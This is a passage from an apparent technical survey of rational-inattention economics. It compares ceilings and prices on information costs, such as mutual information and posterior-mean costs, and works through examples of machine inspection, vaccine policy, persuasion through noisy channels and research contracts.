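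The information radius, or α-mutual information, replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the Rényi divergence and again uses the closest reference distribution. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* motivates it with a rigidity in the Shannon cost. Raising the payoff of one action in a state by one unit of κ changes the ratio of two posteriors in that state by the same proportion, whether the action was ahead by a dollar or by a million. The radius lets that proportion vary, much as economists let the elasticity of substitution between inputs vary in production. It also lets a person learn for certain that a payoff-relevant event has occurred.

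For α below 1, Ui's cost and the radius of order (1 − α)/2 are both increasing functions of the same quantity, which, like Z, is built from weighted means of the signal probabilities. At a given prior they therefore rank all experiments the same way and differ only in how quickly the cost rises. Except in the Shannon case, neither is linear in mixtures, so the net-utility curves do not stay fixed.

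### Costs that depend only on the mean

In many problems the state is a number and the payoff depends only on its expected value, as for a risk-neutral investor or a bidder in an auction. *Posterior-Mean Separable Costs of Information Acquisition* (Mensch and Malik, 2024) studies costs equal to the average of a convex function of the posterior mean, minus the function's value at the prior mean. The leading example is the expected fall in the variance of the state. These costs are still linear, and they reduce a belief over many states to one number, which makes problems in finance and pricing easier to solve. But they no longer determine the posterior, because beliefs with the same mean have the same cost, as in the earlier example with states −1, 0 and 1.

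The tangent line no longer solves the problem by itself either, because not every distribution of means is possible. Suppose an asset is worth −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. An investor can buy it and earn its value, or sell it and earn minus its value, and she pays 0.6 times the expected fall in variance. If the means only had to average to zero, she would choose 0.833 and −0.833, each half the time. But the asset is worth 1 only a third of the time, so a signal that occurs half the time can have a mean of at most 0.667. With her best signal, she buys when the value is 1, sells when it is −1, and does each with equal probability when it is 0, for an expected payoff of 0.4 after the cost.

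In problems like this one, a convex curve must replace the line, and the curve may bend where the limit on the means binds. Mensch and Malik's test of such costs, a stronger version of Denti's condition, therefore lets the analyst move posterior means between problems only in ways consistent with where that limit binds.

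## Which experiments a cost ceiling allows, and the best of them (2017–2026)

Any posterior-separable cost can serve as a limit instead of a charge. A person with a cost ceiling of k may run any experiment that costs at most k, without paying for it, and may not run any other. Her feasible set consists of the Bayes-plausible posterior distributions Q with

Σ Q(γ) T(γ) − T(μ) ≤ k.

Sims's limit on mutual information is the case in which T is minus the entropy. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) treats his limit as one example of a broader model, in which a person chooses an experiment from a fixed set that doesn't depend on the rewards. That set could be almost any collection of experiments, such as just two medical tests. A ceiling on a posterior-separable cost gives the set more structure, which makes the best experiment almost as easy to find as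 when the cost is subtracted from the expected reward instead of capped.

### The structure of the feasible set

Learning nothing costs zero, so it is always feasible. Adding noise to an experiment never raises its cost, so every noisier version of a feasible experiment is also feasible. The feasible set is convex because the cost is linear in mixtures. Randomizing between two feasible experiments costs a weighted average of their costs, which is at most the ceiling k because each cost is at most k.

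Under a ceiling of 0.063 nats, for example, the buyer of the second-hand machine can run the strict inspection or the even-handed one, have the careless clerk record the result of either, or toss a coin to choose between them.

*Contracting for Information* (Wang, 2026) notes that a strictly better experiment costs strictly more. Blackwell's order therefore cannot rank two different experiments with the same cost, so neither is better than the other for every decision. Any experiment that costs less than the ceiling k can be improved until it costs exactly k, for example by sometimes revealing a little more about the state. So a person with this ceiling loses nothing by considering only experiments that cost exactly k, and her payoffs determine which of them is best.

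The choice of T determines which experiments a cost ceiling allows. If the cost is the expected fall in residual variance, a ceiling of 0.0305 allows the strict inspection but not the even-handed one. Under the cost with ρ = 2, a ceiling of 0.135 allows the even-handed inspection but not the strict one.

### Tests with the same cost and different difficulty

Tests on the frontier can differ in difficulty. *Selection Procedures in Competitive Admission* (Hancart, 2026) defines one pass-fail test as more difficult than another if both a pass and a fail on it are better news about the candidate than the same result on the other test. Passing a difficult test is strong evidence of ability, while failing it is only weak evidence against. An easy test is good at identifying weak candidates, because few others fail it. Hancart proves that every type of candidate is at least as likely to pass the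 easier test as the harder one. By contrast, a more accurate test makes a pass better news and a fail worse news.

With two states, any two pass-or-fail tests can be ranked by difficulty or by accuracy. If two different tests cost the same, neither can be more accurate, so one must be more difficult. The table compares three tests of the machine that all cost 0.063 nats at an even prior. The first buyer cares equally about both mistakes, and the second is the one who loses 3 on a faulty machine.

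| Test | Sound machines passed | Faulty machines passed | Posteriors after a fail and a pass | Worth to the first buyer | Worth to the second buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 67.6% | 32.4% | 0.324 and 0.676 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Strict | 40% | 10% | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Severe | 22.6% | 1.4% | 0.44 and 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The two buyers have the same prior and cost ceiling, but the best feasible test is the even-handed one for the first buyer and the severe one for the second, and each would be worse off with the other's test.

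Hancart proves that if every type of candidate has some chance of passing a test and some chance of failing it, there is another test with the same posterior-separable cost and a different difficulty. The proof constructs an easier test in two steps. For the strict inspection, the first step lowers the posterior after a fail from 0.4 to 0.324 and leaves the posterior after a pass at 0.8. This gives a better test and raises the cost from 0.063 to 0.111. The second step moves the posterior after a pass back towards the prior of 0.5, where the test would be uninformative and cost nothing. Because the cost changes continuously, it must return to 0.063 before the posterior reaches 0.5. Here that happens at 0.676, which gives the even-handed test.

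In Hancart's application, two firms or colleges choose tests to attract applicants, who can each apply to only one. The firms can vary accuracy and difficulty within set limits, and information has no cost. If places are unlimited and the average applicant isn't worth admitting, competition leads both firms to use the most accurate test available, at the lowest difficulty that still provides useful information. If places are scarce enough, or firms also compete on wages, there is an equilibrium in which both use the most difficult test. A limit on information cost would therefore not determine which test an organisation uses, because it doesn't fix the test's difficulty.

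### Limits on the average and limits on every result

A cost ceiling limits an average, so a single result can be very informative if it is rare. With a ceiling of 0.111 nats, the first buyer could use a test that passes 28.6 per cent of sound machines and no faulty ones. A pass removes all doubt and reduces entropy by 0.693 nats, over six times the ceiling. But a pass occurs with probability 0.143, and a fail lowers her belief that the machine is sound only to 0.417, so the average reduction is 0.111 nats.

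Suppose instead that no test result could lower entropy by more than 0.111 nats. From an even prior, her belief would have to stay between 0.269 and 0.731. This would not affect her, because she already chooses those two posteriors under the ordinary ceiling. But every test would be useless to the second buyer, who buys only if his belief is above 0.75. Under the ordinary ceiling of 0.111, his best test leads to beliefs of 0.957 and 0.398 and is worth 0.15 to him.

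The ceiling does restrict how far beliefs move on average. With two states, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average distance between the posterior and the prior is at most √(k/2), where k is the ceiling in nats. At 0.111 nats the bound is 0.236, and the first buyer's best test moves her belief by 0.231. At 0.01 nats, her belief can move by at most 0.071 on average, so her accuracy can't exceed 57.1 per cent.

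In *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, Le Treust and Tomala (2019) study a setting with both kinds of limit. A firm earns a fee for each of its projects that investors fund. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad. Investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 on a bad one, so they fund a project only if they are at least 7/8 sure it is good. The firm knows which projects are good and commits in advance to a rule for reporting on them. But it must send its reports as yes-or-no messages through a channel that garbles one in four.

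With one project and one message, the firm gets nothing. The noise in the channel limits every posterior, so even if the firm always reported truthfully, a "yes" would be right only three times in four, and no investor could become more than 75 per cent sure. The capacity of the channel is 0.131 nats per message. If the only limit were that average information could not exceed this capacity, the firm could raise investors' belief to 7/8 with probability 0.298 and otherwise lower it to 0.340.

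Le Treust and Tomala prove that a firm with many projects and equally many messages can come as close as it likes to this second result. To do so, it has to encode its reports on all the projects together, so that every message carries information about many of them. They also prove that no firm can do better, however many projects it has, because what investors receive can't carry more information about the projects than the channel's capacity. Shannon's coding theorem isn't enough to prove that the firm can get this close, because it concerns a receiver who decodes messages as instructed. Investors act on their own beliefs, so Le Treust and Tomala also had to show that these beliefs are close to the intended ones for almost all projects.

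The firm can get more projects funded by combining them in one message. Suppose messages arrive without errors, but the firm can send only one for every two projects. If it reports on only half the projects, investors fund 2/7 of all projects, or 28.6 per cent. It does better to send one message about each pair, saying "yes" if both projects are good, "yes" with probability 1/6 if exactly one is good, and "no" if both are bad. After a "yes", investors believe each project is good with probability 7/8 and fund both. A "yes" comes a third of the time, so they fund a third of all projects. As the firm combines more projects at a time, still sending one message for every two projects, the share funded approaches 51.9 per cent, compared with 57.1 per cent if it could send as many messages as it liked.

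A ceiling on average information describes someone who spreads a fixed capacity over many decisions that she can handle together. Le Treust and Tomala extend the result to a mixture of different problems, where the capacity limits total information across all of them and some problems can receive more than others. A limit on every posterior may better describe a person who makes a single decision with a single noisy instrument.

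### What a higher ceiling is worth

Let W(k) be the highest expected payoff a person can reach under a cost ceiling of k, without subtracting the cost. For the first buyer, W is 0.5 at a ceiling of zero, 0.622 at 0.030 nats, 0.731 at 0.111, 0.881 at 0.328, 0.982 at 0.603 and 1 at 0.693. Her accuracy rises by 12 percentage points over the first 0.030 nats but by less than two over the last 0.090.

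In any decision problem, raising the ceiling k has non-increasing marginal returns, measured by W(k), the highest expected payoff under that ceiling. Suppose a person tosses a fair coin to choose between the best experiment for a ceiling of 0.1 and the best one for a ceiling of 0.3. The average cost is at most 0.2, so this plan is feasible under a ceiling of 0.2. It earns the average of W(0.1) and W(0.3), so W(0.2) is at least that average. The same argument for other ceilings and probabilities shows that W is concave.

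Zhong (2018), in *Information design possibility set*, proves a general version. If V and T are continuous, the set of pairs of expected payoff and expected cost that experiments can produce at a given prior is convex and bounded, and it contains its boundary. A best experiment therefore exists for every ceiling, and W is the upper edge of the set.

The slope of this edge acts as a price. Draw cost on the horizontal axis and payoff on the vertical one, and let a straight line touch the edge at k without crossing it. If the slope of the line is κ, every experiment satisfies

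payoff ≤ W(k) + κ × (cost − k).

Rearranging shows that the best experiment under the ceiling also maximizes payoff minus κ times cost among all experiments. A person who faced a price of κ and no ceiling could therefore choose the same experiment. Sims calls κ the shadow price of capacity, and so do Le Treust and Tomala. If the best experiment overall fits under the ceiling, κ is zero.

The inequality also gives a way of calculating W. Let N(κ) be the highest payoff a person can keep when she pays κ per unit of cost and has no ceiling. For any price, N(κ) + κk is at least W(k), because an experiment that costs at most k earns at most N(κ) plus its own cost times κ. The lowest of these bounds is exact:

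W(k) = min over κ ≥ 0 of [N(κ) + κk].

When the first buyer has a ceiling of 0.111 nats, the bound is 0.772 at a price of 0.5, 0.731 at a price of 1, and 0.784 at a price of 2. The bound is lowest at a price of 1, so 0.731 is the most she can earn.

She can also solve this two-action problem directly. The two mistakes are equally bad and the prior is even, so the best experiment is equally reliable in both states. If it is right with probability a, it costs ln 2 − H(a), where H(a) is the entropy of a belief of a. A ceiling of 0.111 gives a = 0.731, so the posteriors are 0.731 and 0.269, the same pair she chose at a price of 1. The cost rises with a at the rate ln[a/(1 − a)], so the extra accuracy per nat is the reciprocal of that rate, which is 1 at a = 0.731. Raising the ceiling by a hundredth of a nat would therefore raise her accuracy by about one percentage point.

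When the problem isn't symmetric, she can try different prices, using the tangent line to solve the problem at each and raising the price if the solution costs more than the ceiling. This works because the cost of the chosen experiment never rises with the price. Wang proves this by comparing the experiments chosen at two prices, each of which does at least as well as the other at its own price. Adding these two inequalities cancels the payoffs and shows that the difference in prices times the difference in costs can't be positive, so the experiment chosen at the lower price costs at least as much. The argument applies to any cost, posterior-separable or not.

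With two states and a posterior-separable cost, a person who faces a lower price of information chooses an experiment that ranks at least as high in Blackwell's order. Wang notes that this can fail with more states. A lower price can then lead the person to switch to a costlier experiment that is worse for some other decision.

Zhong uses the same geometry for costs between a constant price and a ceiling, where a person pays f(I) for I nats and f is smooth. The best experiment is also the best at a constant price equal to the slope of f at the amount of information chosen. The earlier example, a cost equal to the square of the mutual information, is a special case. With a ceiling, f jumps at k and has no slope there, so the price has to come from the slope of W, which depends on the payoffs.

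### Cost as an extra coordinate

Le Treust and Tomala also solve the problem by concavification, without guessing a Lagrange multiplier on the cost constraint. They add a coordinate for the cost, so each posterior γ becomes the point (γ, T(γ), V(γ)). Averaging these points over an experiment's posteriors gives the prior μ, the average of T, and the expected payoff. The best experiment has the highest expected payoff among those whose average of T is at most T(μ) + k.

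The problem reduces to an ordinary concave envelope of a function of a belief γ and a number t. The function equals V(γ) if t is at least T(γ), and minus infinity otherwise. Because t can be larger than T(γ), a person may leave some of her ceiling unused. W(k) is the height of the function's concave envelope at the point (μ, T(μ) + k).

With the Shannon function, the first buyer's two posteriors become the points (0.731, −0.582) and (0.269, −0.582), both at a height of 0.731. Their midpoint, (0.5, −0.582), is the required point, because the prior has T(μ) = −0.693 and adding the ceiling of 0.111 gives −0.582.

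*Constrained Information Design* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) extends the method to any number of limits, as long as each one restricts an average over posteriors. Each limit adds a coordinate to the function whose envelope is used to find the best experiment. For example, a clinic might face limits on the time its doctors spend on a diagnosis and the risk its tests pose to patients. If both quantities are averages over the posteriors, the function has two extra coordinates.

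### One posterior more than there are states

When information has a price, a decision-maker who uses more posteriors than there are states can shift probability among them until she can drop one. Under a binding ceiling, the shift must also leave the cost unchanged, which removes one degree of freedom. With two states and three posteriors, only one way of shifting probability keeps the average posterior at the prior, and it usually changes the cost. With four posteriors, she can combine shifts so that their effects on the cost cancel, and she therefore may need three posteriors but never four.

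Le Treust and Tomala prove that an optimum needs at most as many posteriors as there are actions, and at most one more than there are states. The first bound holds under a ceiling because merging two posteriors that lead to the same action lowers the cost, so the experiment still meets the ceiling. An optimum can therefore need more posteriors than there are states only when there are more actions than states. In the problems with two states and two actions, both buyers need only two posteriors, whatever the ceiling.

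Doval and Skreta explain why treating the ceiling problem as an ordinary problem at its shadow price can mislead. The ordinary problem never needs more posteriors than states, but the ceiling problem may. Several experiments can be optimal at the shadow price, and those with few posteriors may cost more or less than k, so it may take a mixture of them to cost exactly k. With several limits, the number of posteriors can exceed the number of states by one for each limit that binds. With two states, the clinic might need four posteriors if both of its limits bind, and three if only one does.

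In an example by Le Treust and Tomala, the firm has two projects, one good in each state, and investors will fund either project if they are at least 7/8 sure it is good. With no limit on communication, the firm reveals the state and always gets its fee. If it is limited to an average of 0.131 nats, it can't always bring the investors' probability of one state to 1/8 or 7/8, because that takes 0.316 nats. If it uses two posteriors, it does best by promoting one project, as before, and gets funded 29.8 per cent of the time. If it uses 1/8, 1/2 and 7/8, it gets funded 41.3 per cent of the time, because the middle posterior is the prior, which uses no capacity and leaves more for the other two.

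### A small amount of information that no price produces

*Constrained versus Unconstrained Rational Inattention* (Azrieli, 2021) compares a ceiling on mutual information with a price on it. Wang uses an example from the paper in which the two differ even within a single decision problem. A government can adopt either of two opposing policies or do nothing, and the right choice depends on whether a new vaccine works. The two states are equally likely, and the cost is mutual information. The payoffs in the two states are 1 and −2 for the first policy, −2 and 1 for the second, and 0 in both for doing nothing.

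Each of the two policies has a positive expected payoff only if its state has a probability above 2/3. The government does nothing at beliefs between 1/3 and 2/3, so information that leaves its belief in this range is worthless.

Suppose the government pays a price of κ per nat. If it runs an experiment and then picks one of the two policies, its posteriors are 1/(1 + e^(−3/κ)) and the mirror image, and its payoff net of the cost is

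κ ln[(e^(1/κ) + e^(−2/κ))/2].

This is zero, the payoff from doing nothing, when e^(1/κ) + e^(−2/κ) = 2. With x = e^(1/κ), the condition becomes x³ − 2x² + 1 = 0, which factors into (x − 1)(x² − x − 1) = 0. The only solution above 1 is the golden ratio, 1.618, so κ is 1/ln 1.618, or 2.078. At this κ, the posteriors are 0.191 and 0.809, the experiment's information cost is 0.206 nats, and its expected payoff is 0.427 before subtracting the cost.

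The government learns nothing if the price of information is above 2.078, and buys at least 0.206 nats if it is below. For example, it buys none at 2.1 and 0.218 nats at 2.0. It can buy an amount between 0 and 0.206 nats only at a price of 2.078. At that price, the net-utility curves of the two policies and of doing nothing all touch the same horizontal line, at beliefs of 0.191, 0.809 and 0.5. The government is then indifferent between learning nothing, running the whole experiment, and letting a lottery decide whether to run it, so the price doesn't determine how much it learns.

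With a ceiling of 0.1 nats, the government should run the 0.206-nat experiment with probability 0.487 and otherwise learn nothing. Its posterior is 0.191 or 0.809, with probability 0.243 each, or 0.5, with probability 0.513. The table compares this plan with the best experiments that have only two posteriors.

| Ceiling (nats) | Three posteriors | Two posteriors, always adopting a policy | Two posteriors, one policy or nothing |
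|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.104 | none worth running | 0.087 |
| 0.10 | 0.208 | 0.159 | 0.153 |
| 0.15 | 0.312 | 0.300 | 0.208 |
| 0.206 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.259 |

Up to a ceiling of 0.206 nats, W is linear with slope 2.078, so the shadow price is constant. At 0.206 the lottery is no longer needed, and at higher ceilings the best experiment has two posteriors, which move further apart as the ceiling rises.

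The three-posterior plan is the only optimum when the ceiling is below 0.206 nats. At a price of 2.078 per nat, no experiment gives the government a positive payoff net of cost, so its payoff under a ceiling of k is at most 2.078k. An experiment reaches this bound only if all its posteriors are among 0.191, 0.5 and 0.809, the points where the curves touch the level line. The prior and the ceiling then determine the probabilities of these posteriors.

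Wang proves that the three policies and the particular payoffs aren't essential. Suppose there are two states, each with a uniquely best action, and neither of these actions is best at the prior. If the cost is mutual information, every best experiment has at least three posteriors for some range of ceilings. Caplin and Dean's example, with two bets that pay 2 and a safe action that pays 1.5, satisfies this condition at an even prior. At the critical price of 0.82, the informative experiment has posteriors of 0.92 and 0.08 and costs 0.414 nats. With a ceiling of 0.2 nats, the best plan is to run that experiment 48 per cent of the time and take the safe action otherwise, for an average payoff of 1.66.

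In Wang's own model the ceiling comes from a contract, not from mental capacity. A principal hires a researcher whose cost is either 0.5 or 1 per nat, and only he knows which. Before he finds out, he can secretly invest in better methods, which makes the lower cost more likely. To make the investment worthwhile, the principal has to let a low-cost researcher earn more than a high-cost one. But a low-cost researcher can pretend to have high costs, run the experiment meant for a high-cost researcher, and keep 0.5 for every nat it contains. If an extra profit of 0.05 is enough to make him invest, the principal limits the high-cost researcher's experiment to 0.1 nats, since a more informative one would force her to pay the low-cost researcher more.

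In the vaccine example, the high-cost researcher then has to run the experiment with three posteriors. The principal can get him to do this by paying for that experiment, if she can verify that he ran it. Paying for results works less well. If the researcher may choose any experiment and his pay depends only on the posterior he reports, his expected profit is linear in mixtures of experiments. So whenever the three-posterior plan is optimal for him, learning nothing and running the whole experiment are equally good, and he has no reason to prefer the plan. If all three posteriors earn the same pay, he strictly prefers to report "no news" more often, because that saves him work.

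## How a ceiling and a price differ when the problem changes (2021–2026)

Within one decision problem, a ceiling on information and a price on it are nearly interchangeable. Azrieli proved this for mutual information under two assumptions: no action is best in two states, and the ceiling is too low for the person to learn the state for certain. Her best experiment then uses all the information the ceiling allows, and she would choose the same experiment without a ceiling at exactly one price per nat, the shadow price. As the ceiling rises, the shadow price never increases, and it takes every value between zero and the price at which she would stop learning. The price at which she would stop is finite unless she is indifferent between two actions at her prior, as the buyer of the second-hand machine is at 0.5.

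As Matějka and McKay noted, the equivalence ends when the prior or the payoffs change. A person who faces an information cost adjusts how much she learns, while a person with a binding ceiling learns the same amount and only her shadow price changes. As a result, Azrieli found, such changes lead to opposite conclusions in the two models.

### Changing the payoffs

The first buyer chooses the posteriors 0.731 and 0.269 both at a price of 1 per nat and under a ceiling of 0.111 nats. If the value of a right decision doubles, at a price of 1 she moves to 0.881 and 0.119 and buys 0.328 nats, almost three times as much. Under the ceiling she stays at 0.731 and 0.269, because doubling every payoff doesn't change which feasible experiment is best. Her shadow price rises from 1 to 2.

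Relative payoffs still matter under a ceiling. If her loss on a faulty machine rises to 3, the second buyer's loss, she wants a harder test in both models. Her posterior after a fail is 0.398 under the ceiling, compared with 0.356 at a price of 1, because under the ceiling she can be more certain after a pass only by learning less from a fail.

A new option can have opposite effects in the two models. In both, the buyer turns down a sure payment of 0.60 from the seller. At 0.65, the buyer who pays for information accepts at once and learns nothing, since learning would leave her only 0.620 after its cost. The buyer with a ceiling gets information free up to her limit, so she still uses all of it. She takes the offer about a third of the time and uses her whole capacity on the rest, where her posteriors are 0.782 and 0.218, further apart than before. Her experiment has three posteriors, like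 the government's in the vaccine example. Her average payoff rises from 0.731 to 0.737.

In *Foundations for Optimal Inattention*, Ellis expresses the effect of stakes as an axiom. The Independence Axiom of expected utility theory requires a person who picks f from one menu and g from another to pick the matching mixture of f and g when a lottery combines the menus. In Ellis's model, a person chooses how coarsely to observe the state. If her attention is limited but otherwise free, she is guaranteed to satisfy the axiom only when one of the menus has a single option.

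Suppose a coin flip determines whether the buyer's decision counts, and she gets a fixed payment if it doesn't. This halves the stakes. At a price of 1, her accuracy falls from 73.1 to 62.2 per cent, while under the ceiling it stays at 73.1 per cent. Now suppose the flip determines which of two unrelated machines she faces, and she must make both decisions beforehand. She must now split her 0.111 nats between the machines, and her accuracy on each falls to 66.5 per cent. So even a person with a ceiling can violate the axiom when both menus require attention.

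Caplin and colleagues proved a necessary and sufficient condition for a person's behavior to fit a model in which people choose from a fixed set of experiments. In each problem, the experiment she used must earn at least as much as any experiment she used in another problem would earn there. They call this condition No Improving Switches. It is stricter than No Improving Attention Cycles, which compares only total payoffs across problems. A buyer who is right 70 per cent of the time at a stake of 1 and 80 per cent at a stake of 2 satisfies the weaker condition but can't have a fixed ceiling, because under one she could have run the better test at the lower stake too.

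### Changing the prior

If the first buyer starts out more confident that the machine is sound, her posteriors stay the same at a fixed price, as explained in an earlier section, and she needs less information to reach them. With a ceiling, she can use the same amount of information as before but has less initial doubt, so her posteriors spread further apart.

| Prior | Posteriors at a price of 1 | Information bought (nats) | Posteriors under a ceiling of 0.111 nats | Shadow price |
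|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.731 and 0.269 | 0.111 | 0.731 and 0.269 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.731 and 0.269 | 0.091 | 0.750 and 0.250 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.731 and 0.269 | 0.029 | 0.800 and 0.200 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 (no learning) | 0 | 0.868 and 0.132 | 0.53 |

The two buyers differ most when the prior is close to certainty. At a prior above 0.977, the total uncertainty is less than the ceiling of 0.111 nats, so the buyer with the ceiling learns the truth. These are the machines she was already surest of, and the buyer who pays for information wouldn't inspect them at all.

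Few real limits work this way, and the problem comes more from using mutual information as the measure than from having a ceiling. The mutual information of any given test shrinks as the prior approaches certainty, and Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini based their objection on the same fact. Caplin and colleagues describe a limit that avoids this, which Woodford used in 2012 in a theory of perception called efficient coding. It caps the largest mutual information that an experiment could have across all priors. A perfect inspection has 0.693 nats at an even prior, so a ceiling of 0.111 excludes it even for a buyer who is 99 per cent sure. The buyer can therefore run the same inspections whatever she believes.

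For the usual ceiling, Wang proved in 2026 that no pair of posteriors can remain optimal over an interval of priors on which the ceiling binds. Suppose the pair a and b did, with a below b. Bayes plausibility determines how often each occurs, so at a prior of μ the cost is

H(μ) − [(b − μ)/(b − a)] H(a) − [(μ − a)/(b − a)] H(b).

The last two terms form a straight line in μ, and entropy is strictly concave, so the expression is strictly concave. It would have to equal k at every prior in the interval, but a strictly concave function can equal k at two priors at most. For example, the pair of posteriors 0.75 and 0.25 costs 0.111 nats at priors of 0.4 and 0.6 but 0.131 nats at 0.5, which exceeds the ceiling. Wang states the result for mutual information, but the proof works for any cost with the same strictly convex T at every prior.

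Under a ceiling, three posteriors can stay fixed as the prior changes. In the vaccine example, with a ceiling of 0.1 nats, the government's posteriors are 0.191, 0.5 and 0.809. Azrieli's solution shows that they stay the same for a range of priors, while their probabilities adjust to satisfy both Bayes plausibility and the ceiling. When the prior rises from 0.5 to 0.55, the three probabilities change from 0.243, 0.513 and 0.243 to 0.175, 0.489 and 0.336. With only two posteriors, the probabilities don't have enough freedom to meet both conditions.

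Volatility has a similar effect to the prior. The manager who sets a price under a ceiling of half a bit removes half the variance of market conditions. If that variance is 1, her shadow price of information is 1 per nat. If it doubles, she still removes half and moves her price by half of the ideal change. A manager who pays 1 per nat would buy twice as much information, keep the remaining variance at 0.5 and move her price by three quarters of the ideal change. If the variance fell to 0.5, this second manager would buy no information.

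Luo and Young, in *Signal Extraction and Rational Inattention*, studied the same contrast when the variable changes over time. They consider a government policy that makes shocks to the economy larger. With a fixed capacity of k nats per period, people's beliefs move a fraction 1 − e^(−2k) of the way to the truth each period, whatever the size of the shocks. With a fixed cost per nat, larger shocks lead people to learn more, so their beliefs catch up faster. Responses estimated before the policy would therefore correctly predict behaviour after it in the first model but not in the second.

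A fixed capacity can also be too small for the task. If a variable tends to grow by a tenth each period, errors in tracking it grow too, and the uncertainty of someone who can process less than 0.095 nats per period grows without limit. Someone who can buy information at a constant price buys enough to keep her uncertainty finite.

### Why the curves move

A ceiling, treated as a cost, is not linear in mixtures, so the net utility curves can be drawn only at the shadow price and must be redrawn whenever a change in the problem changes that price. Results about a single problem still hold, including the tangent line and the rule of one posterior for each action, but most comparisons between problems do not.

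Under a binding ceiling, the decision-maker still has the same posteriors in two menus if they have the same prior and she uses the same actions in both. If two different plans were optimal, she could toss a coin between them and merge the posteriors for each action. This would use less information, and she could use what was left over to decide better. The seller's rejected offer of 0.60 therefore leaves her learning unchanged in both models.

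### One ceiling shared by many decisions

Woodford justified a constant price by assuming that any one task takes up little of a person's attention. The accuracy of this approximation therefore depends on how many other tasks the person has.

Suppose the buyer has to decide about two unrelated machines and can acquire at most 0.222 nats of information in total. If the stakes are equal, she uses 0.111 nats on each machine and is right 73.1 per cent of the time. If the stake on the first machine doubles, she shifts information to it until another nat is worth the same on either machine, which happens at a shadow price of 1.55. Her accuracy rises to 78.5 per cent on the first machine and falls to 65.6 per cent on the second. If she faced a price of 1 per nat instead of a ceiling, her accuracy would rise to 88.1 per cent on the first machine and stay at 73.1 per cent on the second.

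With a hundred machines and 11.1 nats, doubling the stake on one machine raises the shadow price only to 1.011. Her accuracy rises to 87.8 per cent on that machine and falls to 72.9 per cent on each of the others. An analyst who observed only that machine could hardly distinguish her from someone who faces a constant price. With two machines, he would see a marginal cost that rises quickly with the amount she learns. Maćkowiak and colleagues consider such a convex cost reasonable in many settings.

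But if the stakes on all hundred machines double together, her shadow price doubles too, and she is still right 73.1 per cent of the time on each. A shared ceiling therefore acts like a constant price when one decision changes, but not when all of them change in proportion, so the better model depends on the change the economist wants to study. A constant price would serve for a rise in the cost of one input to a firm, but it could be badly wrong for a recession that affects all the firm's decisions.

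Luo and Young similarly caution that if larger shocks to one variable increase the losses from mistakes about it, people may move capacity to it from other uses, which changes their responses even though their total capacity stays the same. People who track several variables equalise the marginal value of capacity across them. Luo and Young also report that Sims, who had introduced the fixed capacity limit, argued in 2010 that a constant marginal cost was a reasonable alternative.

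### A ceiling that comes from a contract

A ceiling can bind even when nobody's capacity is limited, as in Wang's contract between a principal and a researcher whose cost is either 0.5 or 1 per nat. The principal first posts a menu of experiments and the payment for each. The researcher then decides whether to invest secretly in better methods. Investing raises the probability of the lower cost from 1/4 to 3/4, and he learns his cost only after making this decision.

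Without the investment, each nat the principal asks of a high-cost researcher also adds 0.5 to the profit she must leave a low-cost one, because a low-cost researcher can pretend to have high costs. If the probability of low costs is 1/4, they are a third as likely as high costs, and she treats the high-cost researcher's information as if its price were 1 + 0.5/3, or about 1.17, per nat. If the probability is 3/4, low costs are three times as likely as high costs, and the price is 1 + 3 × 0.5, or 2.5. In both cases she solves an ordinary problem with a price, and her posteriors don't move when her prior changes slightly.

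The investment adds a second reason for paying a low-cost researcher more. Let D be how much more profit he makes than a high-cost researcher, and φ the cost of investing. Investing raises the chance of earning D by one half, so the researcher invests only if D is at least 2φ. If the high-cost experiment has C nats, D must also be at least C/2, because a low-cost researcher could pretend to be a high-cost one. If the principal wants the investment and pays no more for it than she has to, D is 2φ, so C can be at most 4φ. When φ is 0.025, the ceiling is 0.1 nats.

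Up to that ceiling, a more informative experiment does not increase D, because the investment has already fixed it. The principal can therefore count the high-cost researcher's information at its true cost of 1 per nat instead of 2.5. This matters in the vaccine example, because at 2.5 she would ask him for no information.

| Cost of investing | Limit on the high-cost researcher | What the principal asks of him |
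|---|---|---|
| below 0.051 | below 0.206 nats | as much as the limit allows, with three posteriors |
| 0.051 to 0.126 | 0.206 to 0.502 nats | as much as the limit allows, with two posteriors |
| 0.126 to 0.139 | 0.502 to 0.555 nats | 0.502 nats, the best amount at his true cost |
| above 0.139 | none, as he doesn't invest | 0.437 nats |

A more expensive investment therefore loosens the ceiling and leads to better information, until the principal gives up on it because of its cost. She gives up too early. The investment is worth making up to a cost of 0.150, but she ignores the part of the gain that goes to the researcher as profit. Wang proves that with two cost levels she may give up too early but never too late.

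The model assumes the principal can verify which experiment the researcher ran. Wang's example is clinical trials, where registration and disclosure rules make this realistic. The simple ceiling also requires exactly two cost levels. With three or more, the incentive to invest depends on several differences in profit and doesn't always reduce to a limit on one experiment. In Wang's three-level example, the principal induces an investment that costs more than it is worth.

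### Limits in practice

A price fits information that people buy in units, such as laboratory tests or a mechanic's hours. It also fits attention to one small matter among many. A ceiling fits a capacity that nobody can enlarge or move elsewhere in the time available, such as a student's three hours in an examination or an astronomer's two nights on a telescope. The choice between them can depend on the time horizon. A clinic with two scanners has a ceiling this week, but over five years it can buy a third, and the cost of scanning then looks more like a price.

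Research grants often combine a ceiling and a price. If the investigator must return unspent money, the grant is a ceiling, and she spends it all even on questions that matter little. If she can keep the remainder for her next project, every test has an opportunity cost. The two rules could lead her to run different studies with the same sum.

Perceptual limits are harder to classify. Caplin and colleagues give two reasons why a person's accuracy might not respond to a higher reward. She may already have reached the limit of what she can perceive, in which case a ceiling is the right model. Or she could do better, but only with more effort than ordinary rewards justify. Her accuracy would then look flat over the rewards an experimenter can afford but rise if the stakes were high enough. A ceiling would describe her behaviour in the laboratory, but not the behaviour of a surgeon or a pilot,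 whose stakes are higher.

Luo and Young prefer a fixed price of information to a fixed capacity for modeling households. Consumption growth is more volatile relative to income growth in emerging economies than in developed ones. If all households had the same fixed capacity, they would adjust to shocks at the same rate however volatile their incomes were. If they instead faced a fixed price per nat, households with more volatile incomes would pay closer attention. Luo and Young argue that the fixed-price model better reproduces the difference between the two groups of countries.

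## Laboratory tests of the cost and of the ceiling (2017–2026)

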